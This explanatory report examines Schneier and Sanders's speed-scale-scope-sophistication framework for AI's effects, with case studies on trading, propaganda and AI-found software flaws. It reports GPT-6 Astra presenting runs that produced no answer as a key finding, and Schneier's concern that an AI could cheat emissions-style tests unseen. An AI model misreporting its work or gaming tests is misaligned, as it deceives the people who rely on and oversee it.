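# Speed, Scale, Scope and Sophistication: Schneier and Sanders's Framework for How AI Changes Activities

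## Who proposed the four dimensions and what they claim

Bruce Schneier and Nathan E. Sanders argue that artificial intelligence (AI) can have an advantage over people in four respects: speed, scale, scope and sophistication. They use the list to judge where AI is worth using and to identify which activities it will change. Schneier developed most of the idea alone, in essays and talks about computer security and later about democracy. He and Sanders then stated it briefly together in June 2025 and applied it to government in their book *Rewiring Democracy* (2025).

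Schneier is a cryptographer and security technologist who lectures in public policy at the Harvard Kennedy School. He has written more than a dozen books and testified before Congress. Sanders has a doctorate in astronomy and astrophysics and has led data science teams at WarnerMedia and Legendary Pictures. He has also built software that lets the public help oversee environmental regulation, according to the review *Algorithmic Optimism, Democratic Reality* (2025). Both come to politics as technologists rather than political theorists. In his review of *Rewiring Democracy*, Robert Diab (2026) considers this partly an advantage, because they know what the technology can do.

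### The claim in its simplest form

In the framework, speed means doing a task that people can do, but much faster. Scale means doing in many places at once what a person can do in only one place at a time. Scope means covering more kinds of task than any one person could. Sophistication means taking account of more interacting factors than a person can.

In their 2025 essay *Where AI Provides Value*, Schneier and Sanders concede that AI will often do a job less effectively than a skilled person and "definitely won't always be fairer or more reliable". They argue that people may still use it whenever it has an advantage in one of the four dimensions. Some accuracy is still necessary, since nobody wants software that targets advertisements at random. Once an AI meets that minimum, Schneier and Sanders think it is enough for it to be "merely good and fast, or adequate and scalable".

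Schneier and Sanders both predict that people will use such systems and advise when they should. The prediction can be right even where using AI is a bad idea. In the essay's example, companies buy customer service chatbots because they scale, but customers often find that the bot keeps them from getting help. The advantage in scale explains why companies use the chatbot but doesn't show that they should. Schneier and Sanders therefore suggest looking for a bottleneck, the step whose limited capacity holds back the whole process. AI is worth considering if a lack of speed, scale, scope or sophistication is what holds an activity back, and probably isn't otherwise. They don't name this test, so this report calls it the "bottleneck test".

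Their other question (the "change-in-kind test") is whether the AI's advantage changes the activity in kind, so that it works by different rules or has different effects, or only in degree, so that there is more or less of the same activity.

Speed cameras, which need no AI, show the difference. A camera on a pole does the same job as a police officer with a radar gun. It measures how fast a car is going, and a fine follows if the speed is too high. If one camera replaces one officer, little else changes. This is substitution, in which a machine does the human task and the surrounding activity stays the same. If a few more cameras are added, more drivers pay fines, which is a change in degree. If cameras cover every stretch of every road, day and night, driving becomes a different activity, even though each camera still does only what the officer did. Drivers who used to weigh a small chance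 of a fine against arriving late now face a near-certain fine for speeding, with no chance of a warning instead, and a limit that everyone treated as approximate becomes exact. Schneier used traffic enforcement in much this way in *How AI Will Change Democracy* (2024), a talk at the RSA Conference, a large computer security meeting. He observed that everyone breaks traffic law all the time, so fully automatic enforcement would change how everyone drives.

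The framework has no threshold, such as a number of cameras, at which a difference in degree becomes a difference in kind. Schneier told the online magazine Big Think, in the interview *AI Is a Power Amplifier*, that this point is "very application-specific". That seems right, and it means that the four dimensions aren't enough on their own. Someone applying them also has to know what in the activity depended on the old limit. In the camera example, drivers and police had habits that made sense only while enforcement was rare.

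### From weapons to the workplace

The list began as three words, which Schneier used at the AI World conference in Boston in December 2017 while discussing machines with authority to kill. He had been reading about the subject in an advance copy of Paul Scharre's book *Army of None*. He thought the problem lay less in AI than in autonomy, and in how long people would need to switch off a weapon that had started doing something they didn't want, which could be "a second, a minute, an hour, a day, or never". AIwire's *Fending off AI Armageddon* (2017) reports him saying that the issue was going to be "speed, scale, scope". He did not define the words, and only speed has an obvious place in his argument.

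A few months later, Schneier (2018) gave the three words a clearer role in *Artificial Intelligence and the Attack/Defense Balance*, which divided the work of internet security between what computers do well and what people do well. Computers had speed, scale and scope, so they could launch an attack in milliseconds and infect millions of machines. People could think and reason, so they could tell a real attack from a false alarm and adapt to it as it unfolded. AI mattered because it would let computers take over human tasks and do them at computer speed, scale and scope. Schneier expected defenders to gain more from this than attackers, since defence depended more heavily on slow and easily bored humans. The three words originally described computers in general, and much of what the framework identifies as an advantage of AI is still an advantage of automation.

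*The Coming AI Hackers* (Schneier, April 2021), an essay for Harvard's Belfer Center, moved the claim from a difference in degree to a difference in kind. Schneier broadened "hack" to mean any clever exploitation of a system of rules that its designers neither intended nor foresaw, which makes tax loopholes hacks and tax accountants hackers. He argued that AI systems would in time find such loopholes themselves, and that the resulting hacking would be unprecedented in speed, scale and scope. He called this a difference in kind, though he granted a few lines later that this was perhaps "a bit of hyperbole". An essay in Wired the same month, *Hackers Used to Be Humans. Soon, AIs Will Hack Humanity*, presented the claim to a wider readership.

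In the 2021 essay, Schneier explained why societies' existing ways of dealing with people who exploit their rules may not cope with AI. Courts rule, tax authorities issue guidance and legislatures amend the law, but these remedies developed around human hackers and work at a human pace. Closing a single tax loophole can take years, and an AI could read the entire tax code and find hundreds at once. Each loophole may be of a familiar type that the authorities could handle on its own, but with so many together, the "level of abuse will overwhelm the underlying systems", as Schneier put it in the Belfer Center's *Exploring a World of AI Hackers* (2021). He also noted that lawmakers could use AI to find loopholes in a draft tax law before it passes. He worried about the transition, when capable AI systems can be used on old rules that nobody has tested in this way.

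His main example was high-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell shares far faster than people could. He said that speed alone "makes all the difference" there, and added that these were not AI systems, since they followed rules and strategies that humans had written.

The meaning of "scope" has shifted somewhat since then. In 2021 it referred both to computers being everywhere, so that a new way of hacking one system might work on many others, and to society handing AI a widening range of decisions, from bail to bank loans. By 2025 it meant the range of tasks that a single system can perform.

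Sophistication joined the list with Schneier's book *A Hacker's Mind* (2023). In *Prepare for AI Hackers*, a Harvard Magazine article on the book, Daniel Oberhaus described future AI hackers with superhuman "speed, scope, scale, and sophistication". Schneier stressed in the article how strange these systems are, calling them "a different animal". He gave the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that learned to drive backwards after its owner trained it not to trigger its front bumper. The later definition of sophistication is more modest and concerns the number of factors a system can weigh. That idea goes back to the 2018 essay, which listed among human weaknesses that people can hold only a few data points in their heads. Sanders made nearly the same remark to Big Think years later, putting the human limit at five or perhaps seven ideas.

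In *Ten Ways AI Will Change Democracy* (November 2023), Schneier turned from hackers to ten roles that AI might take on in public life, including teacher, moderator, lawmaker, lawyer, law enforcer and political proxy. He now offered the four dimensions as a way to look for places where changes in degree become changes in kind, because "those are where the societal upheavals will happen". The essay doesn't assign any of the ten roles to a dimension, though.

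Schneier began his RSA talk of May 2024 by saying that replacing humans with AIs "isn't necessarily interesting". He was interested in second-order effects, the changes in the surrounding system that follow the replacement. He sorted his examples into five areas (politics, lawmaking, administration, the legal system and citizens). He ended by matching sophistication to changes in lawmaking, scale to changes in litigation, speed to changes in settling contract disputes, and scope to changes in law enforcement.

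The summary of *Rewiring Democracy* on Schneier and Sanders's page for the book matches the dimensions to activities differently. It still pairs lawmaking with sophistication and dispute resolution with speed, but it moves litigation from scale to speed. It pairs scale with enforcing regulations, and scope with citizens organising and building consensus. None of the predictions depends on these differences, but they suggest that the dimensions are overlapping ways of looking at an advantage, and that assigning a use of AI to just one is partly a matter of taste.

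Schneier and Sanders's joint essay of June 2025 made the question practical. It first appeared in The Conversation, under a headline that asked whether AI will take the reader's job (Berkman Klein Center, *Will AI take your job?*, 2025). They defined each dimension with examples, kept the passage about degree and kind, and added the bottleneck test. In Schneier's earlier writing, the dimensions mostly pointed to places where large changes might happen. With the test, they could also identify places where AI has little to offer, such as automatic suggestions for text messages, which save hardly any time and take away the message's sincerity.

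The older concern with threats continued in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, an October 2025 essay on Schneier's blog. It applies the same reasoning to attackers: an AI agent doesn't have to be better than a human hacker to be useful, as long as it excels in one of the four dimensions. Sanders made the point more generally in a 2025 interview with Scott Douglas Jacobsen, *Rewiring Democracy*, where he called AI a "power magnifying technology" that carries out one person's command with more speed, scale, scope and sophistication than any one human could.

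### The book and its premise

MIT Press published *Rewiring Democracy* on October 21, 2025. Its 43 short chapters fall into seven parts. The introductory part includes a chapter on AI's core capabilities and a neighbouring one called "Why AI Is Being Used", a question the joint essay answers with the four dimensions. The next five parts cover the same areas as the RSA talk: politics, legislators, administration, courts and citizens. Each opens with one or two background chapters on a general problem, such as mistakes, blame, bias or security, then turns to particular uses, such as conducting polls, writing laws or arbitrating disputes, according to the table of contents on Schneier on Security. The last part is about making AI safe for democracy.

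The chapters tend to describe a helpful use of AI and then a harmful one. *Algorithmic Optimism, Democratic Reality* quotes the book's claim that AI can also increase the speed, scale, scope and sophistication "of bias, discrimination, and exploitation". The same review criticizes the book for listing products without evaluating how well they work. Schneier (2025) had already conceded part of this in *My Latest Book*. He wrote that much of the book is speculation, and that it takes an optimistic view of what AI can do because it focuses on second-order effects, and discussing those requires assuming that the technology works. That is a fair way to explore possible futures, but evidence of how well the technology works has to come from elsewhere.

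Schneier and Sanders base the plan on a view of democracy as "an information system that translates individual preferences into group policy decisions" (quoted by Diab) and then carries those decisions out. One of Schneier's examples is a tax rate. Millions of people have views about it, which elections, letters and public hearings carry to a legislature. The legislature settles on one figure, and an agency applies it to every household.

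On this view, democracy has many bottlenecks. A voter with opinions on a hundred subjects must express them by choosing among two or three candidates. Schneier describes legislators' offices sorting constituents' letters into a pile for and a pile against, then comparing the heights. Sanders told Big Think that tens of thousands of Americans die each year while waiting for disability benefits. In each case, the system lacks capacity to handle information, and the four dimensions are the ways AI could add to that capacity. The framework comes from computer security, and this view of democracy allows it to apply to government.

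It is also the most disputed part of the book. The political scientist Virginia Eubanks (2025) objects in *AI Has a Democracy Problem* that people form their preferences as they govern themselves, so a faster machine would have no finished preferences to process.

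## What speed, scale, scope and sophistication each mean

In their June 2025 essay on Schneier on Security, Schneier and Sanders define the four dimensions with examples from image restoration, advertising, office work, board games and biology. Each dimension corresponds to a human limit: speed to how fast a person works, scale to how many places a person can be in, scope to how much a person can learn, and sophistication to how much a person can keep in mind at once. The dimensions don't depend on any view of democracy, though Eubanks objects to one application of the framework.

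### Speed and scale

The essay's example of speed is upscaling, which turns a small or blurry image into a larger and sharper one. Enlarging a picture from 1,000 by 1,000 pixels to 4,000 by 4,000 turns 1 million pixels into 16 million, so most of the detail isn't in the original. A skilled retoucher can fill it in by hand, going by what hair or brickwork usually looks like, while an AI model uses patterns it learned from many other images. The retoucher may do a better job on a single photograph, but a two-hour film has 172,800 frames, and retouching them at an hour each would take one person about 86 years of full-time work.

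For some uses, a slow result has no value. A video game can run on cheaper hardware if the computer draws each frame coarsely and a model sharpens it, but the model may have only a sixtieth of a second per frame. Schneier and Sanders also mention robots, which need help with their movements as they make them.

The essay's example of scale is targeted advertising. A human marketer can study a product's buyers and predict who will respond to which advertisement. AI models do this for every product, website and internet user. Much of it happens through real-time bidding, in which advertisers compete for the space on a page as it loads. Each advertiser's model estimates how likely the visitor is to respond, and therefore how much the space is worth. If a sale brings $20 in profit and the model estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance of a sale, the advertiser can bid up to two cents. The models make thousands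 of these decisions per second, though a human marketer with a few hours could probably make any one of them just as well.

Real-time bidding needs speed as well as scale, and the two dimensions overlap in general. A system that answers in a hundredth of a second can serve 8.6 million people a day, one at a time. One way to separate speed from scale, which Schneier and Sanders don't use, is to ask whether hiring more people would solve the problem. A thousand retouchers could finish the film in about a month, so the film is largely a problem of scale. Sharpening a frame of a video game is a problem of speed, because no number of retouchers could do it in time for the player to see it.

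### Scope

Scope is the range of tasks one system can do. The essay's example is general chatbots such as ChatGPT, which can discuss any topic, argue for any position and write code in any programming language. A person would need several careers to learn as much. Schneier and Sanders think the value comes from combining skills, because employers struggle to find people who are good at software and data science and also know the employer's field. They expect organisations to keep specialists for the best code and the most persuasive prose, and to use AI where a passable version is enough.

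A programmer with 30 years' experience gave an example in the comments under the essay. The programmer asked a chatbot for code to compare two sets of data, and it suggested an existing tool called DeepDiff. Finding it would otherwise have taken "hours of research and some luck", the programmer wrote. The chatbot could help without being the better programmer because its training had covered more tools than one person comes across.

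Wider scope can reduce accuracy because AI often does badly on tasks that are truly new to it. A model learns from examples, and as it accepts more kinds of request, more of them will have few similar examples. A chess program avoids this problem because it only handles chess positions. The same programmer found that about 90% of the chatbot's output was right. The rest was badly wrong, mostly on software with thin or inconsistent documentation, where a model has the least to learn from.

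Between his 2021 essay and the 2025 one, Schneier used the word "scope" in two other senses. In *The Age of AI Hacking Is Closer Than You Think*, which he adapted from *A Hacker's Mind* (2023), he discusses scope in terms of society's capacity to absorb hacks, such as a flood of new tax loopholes. That capacity is a limit of institutions rather than an ability of AI, and under the later definitions the problem is one of speed and scale. In the 2024 talk on Schneier on Security, scope meant the reach of law enforcement, which could become so wide that nobody can evade certain laws. A network of speed cameras has that kind of reach but only one skill, so in the 2025 sense it has scale and hardly any scope. His older predictions about scope are therefore of little use for judging what a versatile chatbot will change. The 2025 meaning seems to have lasted, since the October 2025 essay on AI hacking,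 also on Schneier on Security, applies the word to the range of things AI agents can do.

### Sophistication

A problem demands sophistication more because its factors interact than because it has many of them. Five factors form 10 pairs, but 1,000 form 499,500, and the effect of any one factor may depend on the others. Schneier's example in the 2024 talk was negotiation. People bargain over a few issues because they can't keep more in mind, while two AI systems could bargain over thousands of variables at once.

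The 2025 essay begins with chess, where IBM's computer Deep Blue succeeded in the 1990s by looking a dozen or more moves ahead. It worked through enormous numbers of possible continuations and scored the resulting positions by rules its programmers had largely written. The best chess programs now use neural networks, which are many layers of simple calculations whose settings come from training. These networks often take account of billions of interactions, and nobody can write down the rule they follow. Neural networks have also found new strategies in Go, which has far too many possible moves for Deep Blue's method to work well.

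Schneier and Sanders's other example is AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. This is hard because amino acids far apart in the sequence can end up side by side, so the shape depends on interactions along the whole chain. Older systems tried to calculate the shape from physics. AlphaFold 2 instead relies on 93 million parameters, numbers that training adjusts until the predictions match known structures. Its creators, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, received a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

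The 93 million parameters determine how the model combines factors and aren't factors themselves. A large chatbot has many billions of parameters, so the size of a model is a poor measure of its sophistication. The drawback in both examples is that people can't easily find out why the system gave a particular answer, which Schneier and Sanders concede nobody likes.

### Why accuracy isn't a fifth dimension

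Schneier and Sanders treat accuracy only as a threshold that AI must meet. Skilled people are usually accurate enough already, so accuracy is seldom the reason to replace them. The threshold is higher when a mistake would do more harm. It is low in the bidding example, where a wrong guess loses two cents.

The research group Epoch AI tested this on its own office work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, graded AI models by the standards the group applies to its staff. The test covered six models and 11 tasks, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues count that as failure, because a manager would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was studying so little text that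 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models.

Somebody has to catch such mistakes, and checking takes up much of the time that the AI saves. Suppose a task takes a person 60 minutes. An AI does it in one minute, but checking the result takes 20 minutes, and a third of the results are so bad that the person has to do the task from scratch. Each task then takes 41 minutes on average, so an AI that is 60 times faster saves about a third of the time. The saving is much larger once people no longer need to check. Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable basic chart on its first attempt, so Epoch AI removed that task from the test and now partly automates it.

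The idea that an AI only needs to be accurate enough fits sophistication less well than it fits speed, scale and scope. Biologists use AlphaFold 2 because its predictions are good, and a chess program that weighed billions of interactions would be of little use if it still lost. In these cases, the AI's advantage is its accuracy, which it achieves through sophistication.

### Trading scale for sophistication

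The four dimensions can also conflict. Schneier and Sanders note that with a fixed amount of computing power, more sophistication generally means less scale. For example, 1,000 units of computing might produce 1,000 answers at 1 unit each, or 10 answers at 100 units each. If 1,000 people want to know when an office opens, the 1-unit answers are clearly better. But if 10 people have tax problems that the 1-unit model always gets wrong, its answers are useless however many there are. An office with both kinds of visitor could use 500 units on 500 simple questions and the other 500 on five hard ones, provided it can tell which is which.

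Scale can sometimes make up for a lack of sophistication. If each attempt at a hard problem has a 1% chance of success, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 1,000 succeeds is 1 − 0.99^1000, or more than 99.99%. This helps only if somebody can pick out the 10 or so right answers from about 990 wrong ones. Checking a password is easy because it either opens the account or doesn't, but checking a legal strategy is much harder.

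It also fails when a low-effort attempt has no chance of success, as may happen when each step depends on the one before. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, makes a similar distinction. It classes 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, since many people could divide them up. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already failed.

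### Whether the list is complete

Readers of the 2025 essay proposed additions in the comments on Schneier on Security. Clive Robinson thought the list lacked the most important advantage, "reliable repeatability". Another reader pointed to the energy, water and minerals that AI consumes. A third distrusted the list because all four items begin with S. That doesn't make any of them wrong, but a factor that begins with another letter may have been left out.

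Repeatability is a strength of ordinary software, but today's AI models have less of it. METR looked at how an agent built on GPT-5, a 2025 model, did on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had results that varied between runs on the rest. Schneier described AI as more reliable than people at answering poll questions in the 2024 talk, and as not always more reliable than people at their jobs in the 2025 essay. Like accuracy, repeatability seems to be something an AI needs enough of for the task, and marking exams requires more of it than suggesting recipes does. Resource use isn't an advantage over people, though it matters to whether people should use AI.

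Cost is the strongest candidate for a fifth dimension. If an AI translated letters exactly as fast and as well as a human translator, one at a time, for a tenth of the wage, companies would buy it, and none of the four dimensions would explain why. Schneier and Sanders could reply that low cost works through scale, since a company that can afford one cheap translator can soon afford a hundred. Many of the uses of scale in Schneier's 2024 talk are tasks for which there aren't enough people, often because nobody will pay for more. The reply is fair if the aim is to find activities that will change in kind, because cheaper translation changes little until there is much more of it. But a framework for predicting who will buy AI should include cost.

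### AI and skilled people since 2025

When Schneier and Sanders described scope in June 2025, they allowed that chatbots might not beat skilled people at any single task. That needed qualifying by October 2025, when Schneier and his co-authors wrote on Schneier on Security that AI agents "rival and sometimes surpass even elite human hackers" in sophistication. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues tested public models for METR and found that abilities useful for AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Some abilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. METR rates a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person, and in its original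 measurements the length of task that the best models could complete doubled every four months. METR had already found that AI agents are several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write a program in one go.

METR's comparison somewhat favors AI. The people in its earlier tests were professionals with about five years' experience on average, but they came to each task without background knowledge, as a new employee would. The tasks were also tidier than most real work. AI does worse when the work requires judgment, as Newsroom America also reports. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The gap in designing tests is closing, though, and METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", while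 models a year earlier were clearly below it.

Epoch AI's results support the same conclusion. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six newly tested models met the group's standard for employees. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models in Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. In the October test, Hong and colleagues had found models better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended work. The models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments.

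These results change what scope means in practice. In 2025 it mostly meant being passable at everything. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) describes Fable 5.2 as often expert but uneven, with gaps that are no longer simple errors and are harder to describe. So an employer who sees the model write excellent code can't infer that its research plan is any good, as they might with a talented colleague.

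The definition of sophistication also needs widening to cover mathematics. GPT-6 Astra helped solve problems that had been open for years, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, and scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. A proof that involves only a few factors can still be hard because the argument is long, and step 400 may rely on steps 12 and 250. Deep Blue's lookahead of a dozen moves was an earlier example of this kind of sophistication. Long arguments also require far more accuracy than "merely good". If each step has a 99% chance of being right, a proof of 500 steps has less than a 1% chance of containing no mistakes, so a system that completes one must either make errors much more rarely or find and fix them as it goes.

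## How the framework tells routine uses of AI from transformative ones

Schneier and Sanders use the bottleneck test to determine whether AI is worth using, and the change-in-kind test to determine whether it will change the activity. Schneier on Security's summary of a podcast interview, *When AI Systems Meet Democratic Governance*, has a looser version of the bottleneck test, in which AI becomes viable for governments when its speed, scale, scope and sophistication surpass human capacity. This version omits the bottleneck, which is the most useful part of the test because an AI system may be faster than people at a task that nobody needs done faster.

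The answers can combine in any way. Software that types up a doctor's notes may relieve a real bottleneck without changing medicine much. Automated propaganda also relieves a bottleneck, because writers are expensive, but few people would call that a benefit. A transformative use can be beneficial. If AI let every small town hold well-moderated public debates, local politics might change in kind for the better. A use that fails the bottleneck test can still do harm, as when a useless chatbot stops someone from disputing a bill. Schneier and Sanders say only that AI makes less sense for such uses, not that they are harmless.

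### Suggested replies and service bots

Schneier and Sanders's clearest example of a failure is the feature that suggests replies to text messages. It saves little time because typing is rarely the slow part of a conversation. If a reply takes four seconds to type and a friend reads it ten minutes later, a suggestion that saves three seconds shortens the exchange by about half a percent.

Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues (2023) tested suggested replies in *Artificial Intelligence in Communication Impacts Language and Social Relationships*. They had 219 pairs of people discuss a policy issue by text, with suggestions available to both partners, one or neither. About one message in seven was a suggestion. The suggestions sped up the conversations and made the language more positive. People rated partners who used suggestions as closer and more cooperative, but gave lower ratings to partners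 they suspected of using them.

Schneier and Sanders are only partly right about this example. The speed advantage was real in a live conversation, where both people were waiting for the next message. The loss of sincerity came more from suspicion of AI use than from the suggestions themselves. That may not be reassuring now, since people have much more reason to suspect AI than they did in 2023.

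Customer service bots are harder to classify because the company and the customer have different bottlenecks. The company is short of staff hours, while the customer needs somebody who understands the problem and has the authority to fix it. A bot that answers a million people at once removes the company's bottleneck but may not help with the customer's.

The payments company Klarna shows that gains in speed and scale can come with a loss of quality. In February 2024, it reported that its AI assistant had handled two-thirds of its customer service chats in the first month, doing the work of 700 full-time agents, and that customers finished in under two minutes instead of 11. In May 2025, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had put too much weight on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again.

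Whether customers gain depends largely on what the company does with the staff time it saves. Suppose every customer spends two minutes with a bot, which solves 60% of problems, and the rest then wait 11 minutes for a person. The average falls from 11 minutes to 6.4. With the same bot, the average rises to 18 minutes if the company dismisses so many staff that the queue grows to 40 minutes.

AI can also help with the customer's bottleneck. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 support agents as their employer introduced software that suggested what to write to customers. The agents resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Inexperienced agents gained most, while the best agents became slightly faster but the quality of their work fell slightly. The technology is much like the suggested text message, but here the person typing often didn't know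 the answer. The bottleneck test therefore has to be applied to each situation, and a verdict on "suggested replies" or "service bots" in general doesn't mean much.

### Trading and propaganda

High-frequency trading is Schneier and Sanders's standard example of a change in kind. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022) measured it in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, using 43 days of messages from the London Stock Exchange. The messages showed who had lost as well as who had won, because they included failed attempts to trade, which ordinary market data leave out.

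The study measured trading races, which begin when news changes what a share is worth and the prices traders have already posted are briefly out of date. Other traders rush to take an old price while the trader who posted it rushes to cancel. For a typical large company's shares, these races happened about once a minute, and the winner was usually ahead by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. A person needs about a fifth of a second to react, which is at least 20,000 times as long.

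Races made up about a fifth of all trading volume. The first computer to act on a price that is wrong for a thousandth of a second can make money from it, so firms spend heavily on being slightly faster than one another. Human traders were too slow to use this strategy, which is good evidence for a change in kind. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that investors' trading costs would be 17% lower without the races.

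The evidence on propaganda is weaker. Schneier and Sanders write on Schneier on Security that chatbots have changed the nature of propaganda "by allowing artificial voices to overwhelm human speech". Schneier had worried about this for years. Route Fifty's *When artificial intelligence learns to attack us* (2021) recounts one of his examples, in which researchers submitted 1,000 computer-written comments to a public consultation on Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes. Officials accepted them as the views of real people until the researchers revealed what they had done. A thousand letters used to be a fair sign that a thousand people cared, because each one took a person time to write.

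*Generative Propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) examined a real campaign in which a website with links to Russia began using a language model to write its articles. The site then published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and readers in an experiment found them about as persuasive as the old ones. This was a change in degree because the campaign produced more propaganda of similar quality.

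Conversation may be a bigger departure, because a leaflet can't answer a reader's objections and no party could afford to send a well-briefed canvasser to every voter for ten minutes. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 AI models. The models changed opinions, mostly by making many factual claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. But the participants had agreed to take part, and most people don't regularly argue with political chatbots. Neither study shows that AI-generated political speech has overwhelmed human speech.

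### The record on hacking

Hacking is the framework's oldest subject and the one with the best figures. Security researchers list known software flaws in a public catalogue called CVE. The security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new entries for 2026 by November 13, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). The site CVE.ICU counted 97,664, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the increase to people searching code with AI.

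In October 2025, Schneier, Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron had predicted a surge of this kind. They thought that attackers already had the advantage and that AI might "tip the scales completely". On the blog Schneier on Security, they also outlined a more hopeful sequence in which AI would first help researchers find flaws, then repair them before the software goes on sale, and finally let organisations patch other companies' products themselves. They said that all of this was speculation.

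The balance has not shifted completely so far. VulnCheck finds that attackers still exploit about 1.4% of recorded flaws. Even if that share holds steady, twice as many recorded flaws would mean twice as many exploited ones.

Other counts show slower growth in attacks. Cisco's security researchers found that published flaws rose 105% in a year, while additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws rose 37% (Hinton, 2026, *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*). Microsoft's October update covered 1,415 flaws, of which attackers had exploited one. Google counted 141 exploited flaws between January and August, against 127 in all of 2025, a monthly rate about two-thirds higher. Its researchers attribute the increase to attackers quickly exploiting high-risk flaws, not to a flood of previously unknown ones (Greig, 2026, *Google*). This explanation suggests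 that attackers have gained mainly in speed.

Attackers haven't used most of the flaws that AI finds. Poireault (2026), in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, reported in July that AI was helping research more than exploitation. This fits Schneier's 2018 view that defenders would gain more than attackers, but it doesn't fit his 2025 warning well.

For defenders, however, finding a flaw reduces harm only after somebody confirms it, writes a repair and gets users to install it. Suppose the volunteers who maintain a program can repair ten flaws a month and researchers report eight. Finding flaws is the bottleneck. If AI raises the number of reports to 80 a month, repairs rise only to ten, and the backlog grows by 70 a month. Fixing flaws is now the bottleneck, so better search would only make the backlog grow faster.

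Something like this has happened with Project Glasswing, which the AI company Anthropic started in April 2026 to find flaws in important software. Patrick Garrity went through Anthropic's public ledger in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). By November 2, the ledger listed 37,966 findings, 7,349 of them public and 217 marked as fixed. In eight weeks, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes. The extra reports also take up the time of the people who fix the flaws. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanning service and confirmed only six, all of low severity.

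These numbers exaggerate the gap. Garrity himself found 442 CVE entries that credit Anthropic, twice the number of fixes in the ledger, which Anthropic updates only occasionally. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) notes that the ledger also omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly repair in their own products. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports 629 confirmed patches by the end of November. Late record-keeping could explain much of that jump. But 629 is only about an eighth of the 5,087 flaws the same article mentions, and the security experts in Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* also consider repair the bottleneck.

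Cisco's researchers expect the surge to level off once AI has worked through the existing old code. If they are right, the 2026 surge would be a large change in degree, though the rules that security researchers work by are also changing.

Under one such rule, researchers who find a flaw usually tell the software's makers privately and publish after a fixed period, often 90 days. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts that period to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting in January 2027. Anthropic no longer believes the two assumptions behind the old period, that repairs move at human speed and that nobody else is likely to find the same flaw in the meantime. Garrity's figures also cast doubt on the second assumption, since the ledger listed two duplicate findings in September and 1,670 in November.

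Schneier's prediction also covered tax codes and financial rules. This part is much harder to check because tax loopholes have no public catalogue like CVE. In *AI Doesn't Have to Go Rogue to Break the World*, Schneier (2026) worries most about AI systems that hack rules like these without anyone asking. Volkswagen's engineers knew they were cheating when they wrote software that behaved differently during emissions tests. An AI told to maximise performance and pass the test might arrive at the same trick, and its owners might never find out.

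### The missing threshold

Schneier and Sanders call the point where a change in degree becomes a change in kind a "phase shift", comparing it to events such as water turning to steam. Water boils at 100°C at sea level, so a thermometer shows when the change is near. Propaganda and hacking have no such measurable threshold, so one could object that the test can identify a change in kind only after it has happened.

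The wording of Schneier and Sanders's claims gives the objection some force. In May 2024, Schneier said on Schneier on Security that millions of AI accounts "could fundamentally change the nature of propaganda". Thirteen months later, he and Sanders wrote that the change had happened, but they didn't name anything they had measured in between. Schneier described AI hacking as a difference in kind in 2021, when it was mostly hypothetical, and again in November 2026. He prefers not to give dates because, as he told Harvard Magazine, AI progress is "discontinuous". That is a sensible reason for caution, but it doesn't help people decide when to rewrite a rule.

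As with the speed cameras, it helps to know which habits relied on the old limit, and we can sometimes predict when such a habit will fail. The disclosure period is an example. If a second person is equally likely to find a flaw on any day, and takes m days on average, the chance that the flaw stays secret for t days is e^(−t/m). With an average of 1,000 days, a flaw has a 91% chance of staying secret for 90 days. With an average of 60 days, the chance is 22%, and cutting the period to 30 days raises it to 61%. These averages are invented, but someone with real ones could estimate when a 90-day rule will stop making sense.

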